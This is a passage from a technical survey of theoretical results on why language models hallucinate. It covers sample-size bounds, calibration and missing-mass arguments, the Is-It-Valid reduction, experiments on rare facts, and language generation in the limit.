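Suzuki and colleagues state the sample size in terms of the alphabet. If $|\Sigma|$ is the number of characters, and $n$ is long enough that $1-C(n)$ is less than half of the smaller tolerance, the number of examples is

$$\bar m = \left\lceil \frac{|\Sigma|^{\,n+1}}{1-C(n)}\,\ln\frac{|\Sigma|^{\,n+1}}{2\,(1-C(n))} \right\rceil.$$

The paper's statement of this formula has $|\Sigma^*|$, the number of all strings, instead of $|\Sigma|$. This must be a misprint, because there are infinitely many strings. The last lines of the proof and Suzuki's slides both have $|\Sigma|$.

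The exponent makes the number grow very fast. With 27 characters, the lower-case letters and the space, the possible prompts are as follows:

| Maximum length | Number of possible prompts |
|---|---|
| 5 characters | 15 million |
| 10 characters | 2.1 × 10^14 |
| 20 characters | 4.4 × 10^28 |
| 32 characters | 6.6 × 10^45 |

The question "what is the capital of australia" has 32 characters. Even if 99.6% of prompts had ten characters or fewer, the formula would require about 6 × 10^19 examples for tolerances of 1%. People were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to the United Nations University page *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that rate, sending each string of up to ten characters once would take 234 years.

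A better training method would not help much in the worst case. Suzuki and colleagues show that for any training method and any number of examples $m$, there is a ground truth and a distribution of prompts for which the average hallucination probability is at least 1/2. They spread the probability evenly over $2m$ prompts, so the examples reveal at most half of the answers. If those answers are unrelated to the rest, the method can only guess the rest. Guessing almost always fails when the number of possible outputs is unlimited, but it works half the time on yes-or-no questions, for which the bound drops to 1/4.

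The uniform guarantee needs a limit on length because, without one, the prompts could always be spread over twice as many strings as there are examples. Even with a limit of ten characters, they could be spread over all 2.1 × 10^14 strings, and any method with 10^14 examples would err about half the time or more.

Suzuki and colleagues do not think real language models need this much data. They take the numbers as a sign that theorists must make stronger assumptions that reflect how natural language behaves, instead of trying to succeed in completely general settings. They admit that it is hard to find assumptions that are both true of language and mathematically manageable.

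Two such assumptions seem safe. One is that different wordings often express the same question, so a model that recognises paraphrases needs one example where the Rote Memorizer needs thousands. The other is that a model can work out systematic facts, such as sums, without seeing each one. But neither lets a model work out a birthday that is missing from the data. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that even facts in the data take up memory, and shows that storing arbitrary facts competes with learning rules for the same limited capacity.

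The Rote Memorizer avoids this competition only because its store can be as large as it needs to be. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study models with limited memory but perfect data that include every true statement. In their setting, true statements are a tiny, random share of the plausible ones. A model that recognises all of them with only 10 bits of memory per fact must also accept at least about one in 1,024 of the false ones. More examples would not help, because the model has already seen every fact.

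From Theorem 21, Suzuki and colleagues infer that if hallucination is a practical problem, the data or the algorithm is at fault, not computability. This is a fair reply to the diagonal argument. However, they explicitly count among these data and algorithms that nobody could realistically prepare, and a developer can no more obtain a training set of 10^19 examples than a program that solves the halting problem. The theorem rules out one explanation of hallucination but does not show that developers can avoid it.

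### Which kind of breadth is expensive

The guarantee comes entirely from covering the likely prompts, so the number of examples needed depends on how many such prompts there are. If users ask the 193 questions about capitals equally often and in a fixed wording, only about 1,900 random examples give at least a 99% chance of including every question.

Open conversation is at the other extreme. Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search* reports Google's figure that 15% of its search queries are new. A memorising program with a perfect answer stored for every past query would therefore still return an empty string for about one query in seven. The share of new queries is probably higher for chatbots, because prompts to them are longer than search queries.

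The other two kinds of breadth don't add to this requirement. The range of possible truths is as wide as possible, since the theorem allows any ground truth. The range of output is very narrow, because one acceptable answer to each prompt is enough. Someone who asks the Rote Memorizer for a poem about the sea will get the same stored poem every time.

If an empty reply counts as abstention, the Rote Memorizer never hallucinates, however few examples it has seen. On this reading, it needs a large sample only to answer nearly all prompts.

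### The comparison with data compression

Suzuki and colleagues appeal to Claude Shannon's source coding theorem to support the claim that a small probability of error matters more than an infinite number of errors. The theorem, a founding result of information theory, concerns how far a long random message can be compressed. Shannon's method gives short codes to a set of typical messages and leaves out the rest, even though the rest may be far more numerous.

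Suppose a coin lands heads 10% of the time and someone wants to record 1,000 tosses. There are $2^{1000}$ possible sequences, so a code for all of them needs 1,000 bits. But fewer than $2^{558}$ of them contain 130 heads or fewer, so 558 bits are enough to encode those. This shorter code fails on nearly every possible sequence, but the sequences it fails on come up only about once in a thousand attempts. Engineers readily accept this, and it would be odd to object to the code because of how many sequences it leaves out.

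The comparison shows that counting failures is the wrong way to measure them, but it is less convincing as a reason to ignore them. The sender knows when a sequence has no code and can transmit it uncompressed. The Rote Memorizer's failures are equally obvious, but a false birthday from a real language model looks just like a true one.

Making failures rarer is also easier in compression. By coding longer sequences, an engineer can make failure less likely while using fewer bits per toss, down to a limit of about 0.47 for this coin. For the Rote Memorizer, halving the permitted error at least doubles the number of examples that the proof requires. Suzuki and colleagues say that whether hallucinations are negligible depends on the application, and claim only that they can be negligible wherever the error tolerances of information theory cause no practical problems.

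### When users ask something new

Theorem 21 assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. Bowen Xu agrees that hallucination can be largely mitigated under this condition, but argues that an intelligent system in an open world cannot rely on it.

The guarantee weakens gradually when the condition fails. Suppose a model errs on 1% of prompts, and a year later 5% of prompts concern events after its training. If it gets all of these wrong and does as well as before on the others, it will err on just under 6%. In general, the hallucination probability can rise by at most the share of prompts that has shifted. So the objection is serious for a system that answers questions about the news, but much less so for one that answers questions about a finished archive.

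Such shifts can be large. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) tests a prediction, based on missing mass, that discovery and hallucination should rise together. They did on held-out examples from the same November 2024 snapshot as the training data, but not on examples from September 2025. The later examples were nearly 13 times as far from the training data as the held-out ones, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions. The paper attributes the failed prediction to this shift.

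### When rare errors are costly

A low probability of error can still mean many errors. If a chatbot receives 2.5 billion messages a day and errs on one in a million, it makes 2,500 errors a day. Developers would struggle to confirm that the rate is so low. If they test a model on 10,000 random prompts and find no errors, they can be 95% confident only that it errs on fewer than about 3 in 10,000. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that would still allow about 750,000 errors.

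Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe how to forecast failures beyond such a test, across up to a thousand times as many prompts. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce an unwanted response, then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities, which they found grows predictably with the number of prompts. They studied behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry rather than making false statements, but the problem of scale is the same.

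Hallucination probability also counts every error equally, whether it concerns a birthday or the dose of a drug. If the harm from one error is limited, making errors rare enough will make the expected harm small, but how rare they must be depends on that limit. If each error costs $10 million, an error rate of one in a million costs an average of $10 per prompt, the same as a rate of one in a thousand when each error costs $10,000.

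## The argument that perfect data still produce errors

Suzuki and colleagues' conclusion that errors are rare depends on having enough data to include almost every likely prompt. Real collections of text leave many facts out, and Kalai and Vempala calculate how this affects the error rate. They assume that a model reproduces the statistics of its training text well and that no pattern connects the facts in the text with the missing ones. The model must then produce falsehoods at about the rate at which new text from the same source would state a missing fact. This holds even if every training document is true and, unlike the diagonal argument, gives an error rate.

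### Facts without a pattern

Kalai and Vempala call a plausible piece of information a *factoid*. A true factoid is a fact and a false one is a hallucination. The sentence about the tuna sandwich is a factoid, and so is a reference to a research article.

Their setting is simpler than real life. Documents come independently from one unchanging source, each contains at most one factoid, and every factoid in the source is true. The model writes documents without a prompt. False training data or misleading prompts would probably cause more errors, but Kalai and Vempala concede that other features of real text, such as several facts in one document, might reduce them.

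The argument rests on two assumptions about the world. One is sparsity, which means there are far more false factoids than true ones. For every lunch someone ate, there are thousands of plausible lunches they didn't eat. The other is regularity, which means that, given the training data, every factoid missing from them is equally likely to be true and has the same expected probability in the source.

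Strict regularity fails even for lunches, because someone who had a sandwich in one restaurant on Tuesday did not have soup in another at the same time. Kalai and Vempala therefore also prove a version in which the most likely missing factoid may be up to $r$ times as likely as the average one. The bound weakens as $r$ grows. They exclude people who eat the same lunch every day, since a model could learn the habit and correctly state what they ate on days missing from its training data.

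### What calibration requires

Let $p(y)$ be the probability of factoid $y$ in the source and $g(y)$ its probability in the model's output. To check calibration, we group all factoids with the same $g(y)$. The model is calibrated if, in every group, $g(y)$ equals the average of $p(y)$.

Suppose a source produces reports of lunches, and the training data contain 200 different facts that make up 80% of the source's probability. The missing mass is the other 20%. Suppose also that the data don't mention a million other plausible lunches, of which 50 really happened. A model could give each of the 200 known facts a probability of 0.4% and each of the million other lunches 0.00002%. This model is calibrated, because the first group has a total probability of 80% in both the source and the model, and the second has 20% in both. But 999,950 of the million lunches didn't happen, so the model writes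 a falsehood almost exactly 20% of the time.

Calibration in this sense is a weak requirement. A model that gives every factoid the same probability is calibrated, although it has learned nothing and is nearly always wrong. A model identical to the source is also calibrated and is never wrong, but no training method could find it except by luck, because the data don't show which 50 of the million lunches happened.

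Kalai and Vempala measure miscalibration by replacing each $p(y)$ with its group average and calculating how much of the model's probability would have to move to match the result. For the main bound, they group factoids with similar rather than identical probabilities. They apply this measure to pieces of information, not to tokens. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, is naturally calibrated at the level of tokens, but it mostly writes gibberish, which is a bigger problem for it than hallucination.

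### The bound on hallucination

For any training method, with probability at least $1-\gamma$,

$$g(H) \ge \widehat{MF} - \mathrm{Mis}(g,p) - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\gamma} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

Here $g(H)$ is the probability that the model produces a false factoid, and $\mathrm{Mis}(g,p)$ is the model's miscalibration. $\widehat{MF}$ is the monofact rate, which is the singleton rate with facts counted instead of prompts, and $n$ is the number of training documents. The ratio of true factoids to false ones is at most $e^{-s}$.

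The proof combines three observations:

1. The monofact rate is close to the missing mass. The last term allows for the difference, which is about 0.6 percentage points for a million documents and 99% confidence.
2. A calibrated model gives the missing factoids at least about as much probability as the source does. Averaging within a group can move probability from missing factoids to known ones, but only a little, because the known ones are so few.
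3. Nearly all the missing factoids are false and the model has no way to pick out the true ones, so nearly all of this probability falls on falsehoods.

Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about lunches state a fact that appears only once. A calibrated model would then invent about half of the lunches it writes about. They also show that the bound cannot be much higher in general, because a model like the one with the 200 known lunches is almost calibrated and hallucinates no more often than the monofact rate.

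However, this bound is no use for birthdays. At 99% confidence, the sparsity term is 300 times the ratio of true factoids to false ones. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones (ignoring leap years), so the term is about 82 percentage points. Subtracting it from a monofact rate of 20% would give a negative lower bound, which is compatible with an error rate of zero.

### From generating text to judging it

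Kalai and colleagues reach a much better bound for birthdays by comparing generation with a simpler task, Is-It-Valid, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Half the test statements are valid ones from the source, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from all plausible errors.

Any language model can take this test. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of valid statements, $\mathcal E$ the set of errors and $\hat p$ the model's distribution. We count the model as judging a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$. If $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is its rate of wrong judgements on the test, their Corollary 1 is

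$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta.$$

The second term on the right is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The third, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the source's text that does.

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up half of the test. If the model accepts an error as valid, it generates that error with a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, but the error makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$ of the test. So the model generates such errors at least twice as often as it misclassifies them on the test.

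If the model rejects valid statements that make up 20% of the source, these rejections make it wrong on 10% of the test, because only half the test statements are valid. If $\delta$ is zero, 20% of the model's own output also lies below the threshold. Little of this output can be valid, because each valid statement below the threshold has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal E|$, for a total of at most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$. The rest are errors.

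The inequality holds for every model, whatever causes its wrong judgements. Kalai and colleagues can therefore apply what statisticians already know about classification errors to text generation. Their Theorem 1 extends the result to models that respond to prompts, where the second term becomes the largest number of valid responses for any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong responses for any prompt.

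### Why pretraining keeps miscalibration small

The bound matters only if $\delta$ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it so, because pretraining minimises the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal L(\hat p) = \mathbb E_{x\sim p}[-\log \hat p(x)],$$

which penalises a model for giving low probability to text that the source produces.

Suppose 80% of the source's text lies above the threshold, but only 70% of the model's output does, so that $\delta$ is 10%. We could scale up all the probabilities above the threshold until they add up to 80%, and scale down the others until they add up to 20%. This would reduce the cross-entropy by about 0.026, using natural logarithms, without teaching the model any new facts. In general, $\delta$ is exactly the size of the slope of the cross-entropy under this rescaling. If the slope isn't zero, training can still easily improve the model by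 rescaling.

This argument assumes that the model can make the adjustment and that training runs long enough to find it. The argument makes a small $\delta$ likely but doesn't prove it for any real model. In principle, developers could check whether $\delta$ is small by comparing a sample of training text with a sample of the model's output.

The available evidence is less direct. Both papers reprint an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 is well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. But the chart covers confidence in answers to a multiple-choice test, which, as Kalai and Vempala note, is not the calibration their theorem requires.

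### The birthday example

Theorem 2 of Kalai and colleagues covers what they call arbitrary facts. Each prompt, such as a question about someone's birthday, has one correct answer, which chance selects from a list independently of all the other answers. The source gives either this answer or "I don't know", which never counts as an error. With $N$ training examples and singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$, any training method satisfies the following with at least 99% probability:

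$$\mathrm{err} \ge \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{w} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt N} - \delta.$$

Here $w$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has. The 2 in the second term stands for the two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know".

The proof uses the fact that the model cannot depend on birthdays missing from its data. We can therefore imagine that someone draws these birthdays at random after training. However the model judges these people's birthdays in the Is-It-Valid test, it will then be wrong half the time on average. If these people account for 20% of the questions that the source answers, the rate of wrong judgements is at least about 10%, and doubling it gives 20%. In the diagonal argument of Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, someone also settles the truth after seeing the model, but chooses it to make the model wrong, whereas this proof needs only a random draw.

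Suppose a model is trained on a million birthday examples and the singleton rate is 20%, meaning 200,000 of the examples concern a person who appears only once. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the second term is about 0.5 percentage points. The third term is 11.8 points. Subtracting both from 20% gives a bound of about 7.7%, minus miscalibration. With 100 million examples and the same singleton rate, the third term shrinks to 1.5 points and the bound rises to 18%, again minus miscalibration.

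The theorem also has a second half, which guarantees that some perfectly calibrated model errs no more than a certain amount. The table shows both halves for a singleton rate of 20%:

| Birthday examples | Minimum error rate, before subtracting $\delta$ | Error rate that a calibrated model can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | No minimum | 24.1% or less |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% or less |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% or less |
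| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% or less |

The minimum rises with more data only because the singleton rate stays fixed at 20% in every row. With more examples, the singleton rate estimates the missing mass more reliably. The minimum for a million examples is low mainly because the proof includes a generous margin for unrepresentative samples.

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is easy to misread because the singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. If 1,000 examples mention 8 famous people 100 times each and 200 other people once each, then 96% of the distinct facts appear only once, but the singleton rate is 20%. The errors concern people who never appear in the data, so the theorem can hold even if the model memorises all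 200 birthdays that appear once.

A model could avoid all these errors by answering for people in its data and saying "I don't know" for everyone else. This is consistent with the theorem because, if the source always gives a date, such a model has a $\delta$ of about 20%, which cancels the singleton rate. But pretraining discourages this behaviour, because a model that gives zero probability to dates that occur in the source has infinite cross-entropy. A base model learns to abstain about as often as writers do in its training text, and Kalai and Vempala point out that writers seldom start to state a fact and then admit ignorance.

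### When every fact appears several times

If the designers limit the model to questions about 100,000 well-known people, each of whom appears ten times in a million training examples, the singleton rate is zero. The lower bound is then negative and rules nothing out, and the second half of the theorem guarantees that some calibrated model errs at most 1.3% of the time. In their 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues state more generally that facts without repeated support in the training data cause unavoidable errors, but recurring regularities such as grammar do not.

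A real model can still make errors when the lower bound on its hallucination rate is zero. Kalai and Vempala expect most references to books and articles to appear several times in a large training set, because authors list their work on their own pages and several indexes copy it. They therefore see no statistical reason for a pretrained model to invent references. But models have invented them, and in one case a court fined lawyers $5,000 over made-up legal citations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that such models may lack the capacity to store every reference along with everything else in their data. If so, these hallucinations need a different remedy from the errors about lunches. The bound applies separately to each type of fact, so the same model can have a high minimum hallucination rate for lunches and a minimum of zero for references.

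They also see no statistical reason for errors when a model summarises or translates a document it has been given. If a system can check the output against the document, it can filter out the mistakes.

The singleton rate is a reliable estimate of the missing mass only when the training examples are independent draws. Copying every training document would reduce the rate to zero without adding any of the missing birthdays. Developers also routinely remove duplicates, which can make a common fact look rare. Counting singletons in a real training set may therefore give a poor estimate of the missing mass.

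A larger collection should help, but perhaps slowly. Kalai and Vempala observe that in many kinds of data, a constant share of the distinct entities appears exactly once, however large the dataset becomes. The monofact rate can still fall, because it is a share of documents rather than entities. For any fixed source, the missing mass eventually shrinks towards zero, as Suzuki and colleagues' theorem requires.

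### Models that are not calibrated

Both bounds subtract miscalibration, but Das and Srivastava show that giving up calibration is not enough by itself to avoid errors. They replace calibration with a simpler quantity, the innovation rate $g(U)$, the probability that the model produces a statement not found in its training data.

They keep the sparsity assumption, in the form that the source contains at most $K$ facts, and the assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be one of them. If there are $|U|$ unseen statements, each is then a fact with probability at most $K/|U|$. It follows that, with probability at least $1-\gamma$,

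$$g(H) \ge g(U)\left(1-\frac{K}{\gamma|U|}\right).$$

With 1,000 facts, a billion unseen statements and 99% confidence, at least 99.99% of the new statements the model produces are false. The formula does not include the size of the training set. Kalai and Vempala's bound becomes uninformative for very large training sets unless they also assume that the missing facts have equal expected probabilities. Das and Srivastava do not need this assumption.

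Suppose the missing mass is 5%, but a badly trained model produces unseen statements 35% of the time. Its miscalibration is about 30 percentage points, so Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on hallucination is negative and therefore uninformative. Das and Srivastava's bound, however, implies that nearly all of the 35% is false. Miscalibration helps only if it moves probability from unseen statements to known ones. In this framework, a model can avoid hallucination completely only if it never produces unseen statements.

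This result follows almost directly from its assumptions. If true statements are very rare among the unseen ones and nothing distinguishes them, new statements will nearly always be false. The framework also defines a fact as a statement that the source can produce, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain would count as a hallucination. The practical advantage of the innovation rate is that a developer can measure it without knowing what is true.

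In *No Free Lunch*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2025) also don't rely on calibration, but they don't assume that unseen statements are all alike. They ask when a training method that uses only true examples can keep the hallucination rate low.

Their first result is about a method that must choose its model from a fixed list. Suppose the list has two candidates, one that outputs a random number between 0 and 0.5 and another that outputs a random number between 0.5 and 1. In the first possible world, the valid numbers are everything in the lower half and a large but finite set scattered over the upper half. Half the training examples come from the lower half and half from the scattered set. The first candidate's output is always valid, while the second's is invalid with probability 1, because a random number has zero probability of being in a finite set. In the second possible world, the two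 halves are swapped.

The examples look the same in both worlds until a number repeats, and the scattered set can be large enough to make a repeat unlikely. In at least one of the worlds, any method will therefore choose the candidate that is always wrong at least a third of the time, even though the other candidate is always correct in that world. This is partly because the method must choose between only two candidates. A method that could output any distribution could avoid errors by repeating its training examples.

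Wu and colleagues therefore also consider methods with no such list, and require the model to be as informative as the source. One way they measure informativeness is by the probability of statements outside the training data, which is the innovation rate. They prove that a method can meet this requirement and keep hallucination arbitrarily low if the range of possible truths has a finite *VC dimension*. The VC dimension is the largest number of statements for which every combination of true and false occurs among the possible truths.

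In the earlier example of capitals, the VC dimension is 1 if there are only two possible rules: the capital is always the largest city, or it is always the second largest. If each of the 193 countries has ten candidates and its capital is independent of the others, the VC dimension is 193. In the worst case, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension. The VC dimension for a million unrelated birthdays is a million, so a method needs to see most of them, as Kalai and Vempala's argument would suggest.

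The method in the proof keeps every possible set of facts consistent with the examples. It then picks the most informative model that stays almost entirely within each of these sets. This takes far too much computation to be practical, but it shows why Das and Srivastava's conclusion depends on their assumption. A model can safely say something new if its designers know enough about which truths are possible.

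### Experiments on rare facts

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how rare facts relate to hallucination in models small enough to control. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The facts were film records from the database IMDb, each with an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A bigram model can produce a false record by joining the start of one true record to the end of another that shares an item with it.

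Miao and Kearns trained each model on 10,000 records and had it generate 10,000 more. They varied the monofact rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often records were repeated. The hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. It did not reach 100% because miscalibration also rose with the monofact rate. They did not check the inequality itself and used it only as a guide to which quantities should move together.

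They then changed miscalibration while keeping the monofact rate fixed. They counted 312 of the 5,000 training records, about 6%, one extra time. In some cases this halved the hallucination rate. Counting all the records one extra time had no such effect, because it left the model's probabilities unchanged.

For a more realistic test, they wrote 10,000 synthetic biographies, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, subject of study, job and employer. They then fine-tuned four older models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, which means they trained them further on samples of these biographies. The monofact rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and models trained on data with fewer rare facts hallucinated less.

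In one run with the smallest T5 model and a monofact rate of about 28%, Miao and Kearns trained normally for the first two-thirds of the time, then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. The hallucination rate fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly where it had been before the change, but it would have kept improving slowly if normal training had continued.

The effect of repetition also depended on the type of model. Late repetition reduced hallucination in both T5 models but increased it in both GPT-2 models. Repetition at the start of training reduced hallucination in the GPT-2 models by 8% to 10%. Repetition at both stages helped none of the four models. The theory doesn't predict these differences because it doesn't include a model's design, so the 40% reduction is not a good guide to what would happen in a current chatbot.

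The method adds no facts to the data. It makes the model more likely to produce a few facts that it has learned well, and Miao and Kearns warn that the model may produce these too often. They also leave open whether repetition would harm a model's ability to learn general rules.

Das and Srivastava repeated the bigram experiment and found that the innovation rate and the hallucination rate were exactly equal. They then trained models on 2,350 customer reviews. Each model chose the next word based on the one to six words before it. Human judges and four language models decided whether each new text could be a review, and the share that failed closely followed the innovation rate. But this test measured whether a text made sense as a review, not whether its claims were true. Such simple models often produce nonsense when they write something new, so the result may not apply to models that write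 fluently.

### Facts that follow from a rule

The argument depends on the missing facts being arbitrary. Birthdays fit this assumption well. A few can be inferred from others, since twins usually share a birthday, and other clues may narrow the possible dates. But even given that someone was born in autumn, about 91 dates would remain, and a model's guess would be wrong about 99% of the time.

The argument doesn't apply to arithmetic. There are about 8 × 10^19 ways to choose two ten-digit numbers to add, so a billion examples would leave out nearly all of them, and the missing mass would be almost 100%. If sums were arbitrary facts, a calibrated model would get almost every new one wrong. But the rule for addition gives every answer, so anyone who has learned it can do sums that nobody has written down.

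The same is true of spelling and grammar. Most long sentences a language model writes are new, but base models rarely misspell words, because the same words and patterns recur throughout the training text. In the Is-It-Valid test, a model can learn to recognise a misspelling in a sentence it has never seen, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is small and the bound is small too. Das and Srivastava's assumption fails here for the same reason, since a correct new sum and an incorrect one are not equally likely to be true even though neither is in the data.

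A model can still get such cases wrong if it is unable to represent the rule or has not learned it. Kalai and colleagues call this a poor model. Their Theorem 3 covers prompts with exactly one correct answer out of at least $C$ choices, where "I don't know" is not allowed:

$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal G).$$

Here $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal G)$ is the lowest error rate that any model of a given type can achieve on the Is-It-Valid test. The bound has no calibration term, so it applies to a model that must always answer even if that model is miscalibrated.

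Their example is a trigram model that has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". The model can use only the last two words of each prompt, which are "out of" in both cases. It must treat the prompts alike, so its error rate is at least 1/2, however many correct examples it was trained on. A model that could use the earlier words would not have this limitation.

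Letter counting is a more recent case. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although there is only one. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did similarly badly, with answers as high as 7. One reason is that these models receive tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" instead of separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which works through intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. If the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the better result came from a better method and not from more facts.

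There are also rules that no practical model could learn from examples. Kalai and colleagues consider questions in which a model must decrypt a message. The training data contain only correct answers, all determined by a secret key. But if the code is secure, no efficient program can distinguish a correct decryption from a random message without the key. With a million possible messages, a calibrated model that never abstained would get almost every new question wrong, just as it would if the answers were arbitrary.

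## The trade-off between avoiding errors and producing the full range of valid output

Sums and grammatical sentences, unlike birthdays, follow patterns that a learner can use to produce new valid output. Theorists of *language generation in the limit* study what a learner can do if it has a list of possible patterns and sees only valid examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that such a learner can always reach a point after which all its new output is valid. Others have since proved that the learner often cannot do this and also cover the full range of valid output.

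In this theory, breadth means the range of output, not the range of questions. The basic setting has no questions, and the learner may choose which valid string to produce.

### Identifying a language and generating from it

The learner has a list of candidate languages, each an infinite set of strings, and knows that the list includes the true language, $K$. An imagined adversary picks $K$ and shows the learner its strings one at a time, in any order. Every string in $K$ must eventually appear, and no invalid string ever does. The learner can check whether a candidate contains a given string, but not whether $K$ does, because it doesn't know which candidate $K$ is. It also gets no feedback on whether its outputs are valid.

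In Gold's version, the learner must name $K$ after each example, while in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's version it must output a string of $K$ that the adversary has not yet shown. Both use Gold's criterion of success, which is that the learner makes no errors after some finite time.

*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) contains an example with integers in place of strings. The candidates are the set of all integers and, for each integer $i$, the set of integers from $-i$ upward.

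No learner can identify every language on this list. Suppose the adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on. The true language could be the integers from 0 upward, so the learner must eventually guess that set. The adversary then shows −1 and continues with larger numbers until the learner guesses the integers from −1 upward, then shows −2, and so on. If this never ends, the adversary shows every integer, so the true language is the set of all integers, but the learner has guessed something else infinitely often.

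Gold proved in 1967 that identification is impossible even for some simple lists, such as the regular languages, those that a machine with fixed, finite memory can recognise. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly when it is possible. Each candidate needs a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its strings that no smaller candidate inside it also contains, and a program must be able to list these strings. The set from −3 upward has the tell-tale {−3}, because any candidate that contains −3 also contains everything above it. The set of all integers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers has a smallest member, say −50, and the set from −50 upward contains that whole finite set. If the list didn't include the set of all integers, the learner could succeed by always guessing the set that starts at the smallest number seen so far.

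Learning by enumeration fails here because a candidate that is too large never conflicts with a valid example.

But generating from these languages is easy, because the learner can always output a number larger than any it has seen. Every candidate that contains 5 also contains 6, 7, 8 and so on, so this output is valid from the first example onward, whichever candidate is the true language.

### An algorithm for any list

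In the integer example, some unseen numbers are certain to be valid because every candidate that fits the examples contains them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also describe a list of languages for which no unseen number is ever certain. Each language on the list consists of an arithmetic progression, such as 3, 7, 11 and so on, plus some finite set of other integers. No unseen number is certain because all the examples so far might come from the finite set. The learner can still succeed by taking the gap between the two largest numbers so far and adding it to the largest. Eventually the adversary will have shown the whole finite set, and soon afterwards the two largest numbers will both belong to the progression. Every output from then on is valid, although the learner cannot determine when this point has been reached.

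Their general algorithm works for any list. At step $t$, the learner does the following:

1. It takes the first $t$ candidates and discards those that lack any of the examples.
2. It marks a remaining candidate as *critical* if that candidate lies entirely inside every remaining candidate before it on the list.
3. It outputs the first unseen string of the last critical candidate.

Suppose the truth is 40th on the list. Each of the 39 candidates before it either contains every string in the truth or is missing at least one. If a candidate is missing a string, the adversary eventually shows that string and the learner discards the candidate. Once all such candidates are gone, the truth is critical. The last critical candidate is then either the truth itself or a later candidate contained in it, so all its strings are valid.

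For example, the list could be "all integers", "from 0 upward", "from −1 upward", "from −2 upward" and so on. If the smallest number seen so far is −1, the learner discards "from 0 upward". "All integers" and "from −1 upward" are critical, but "from −2 upward" is not, because it isn't contained in "from −1 upward". The learner therefore generates numbers from −1 upward. These are valid, but if the truth is all integers, the learner leaves out everything below −1.

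No program can check in general whether one infinite language lies inside another, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan also give a version that compares only finite parts of the candidates and gradually enlarges them.

Their theorem puts no limit on how long the early errors last. For a finite list, they prove that some fixed number of distinct examples is always enough to end them. Charikar and Pabbaraju prove something similar for infinite lists, except that the number also depends on which language is true. Suppose the true language is tenth on the list, and the largest finite set of strings it shares with any combination of earlier candidates has 50 members. Then 51 distinct examples are enough, in any order. Their algorithm needs to know which of these overlaps are finite, though. They prove that no algorithm can give such a guarantee just by checking which strings belong to which candidates,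 even when there are only two.

None of this conflicts with the diagonal argument of Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli. Their model must give the correct output for every input, whereas this learner can output any valid string.

### Why full breadth requires a risk of error

Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a learner could generate validly and still cover the whole language. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas answer this in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. They replace the adversary with random sampling. The learner receives a set $S_n$ of $n$ examples, drawn independently from a distribution that gives some probability to every string in $K$ and none to any other string. It then produces a trained model $G_n$. If $\mathrm{supp}(G_n)$ is the set of strings that this model can produce, their two requirements are as follows:

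$$\text{Consistency:}\quad \Pr[\mathrm{supp}(G_n) \subseteq K \setminus S_n] \to 1$$

$$\text{Breadth:}\quad \Pr[\mathrm{supp}(G_n) \supseteq K \setminus S_n] \to 1$$

Consistency means that, with enough data, the model almost certainly cannot produce any string outside $K$ or repeat a training example. Breadth means that it almost certainly can produce every valid string that isn't in its training data. In this framework, a model hallucinates if it can produce even one string outside $K$, however unlikely that string is.

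A learner can meet both requirements if the list is identifiable in Gold's sense, because it can work out what $K$ is and then generate all of it. If the list isn't identifiable, no learner can meet both, provided a program can always determine whether the trained model can produce a given string. This condition holds for any model that generates one token at a time with finite computation per token, which includes current language models.

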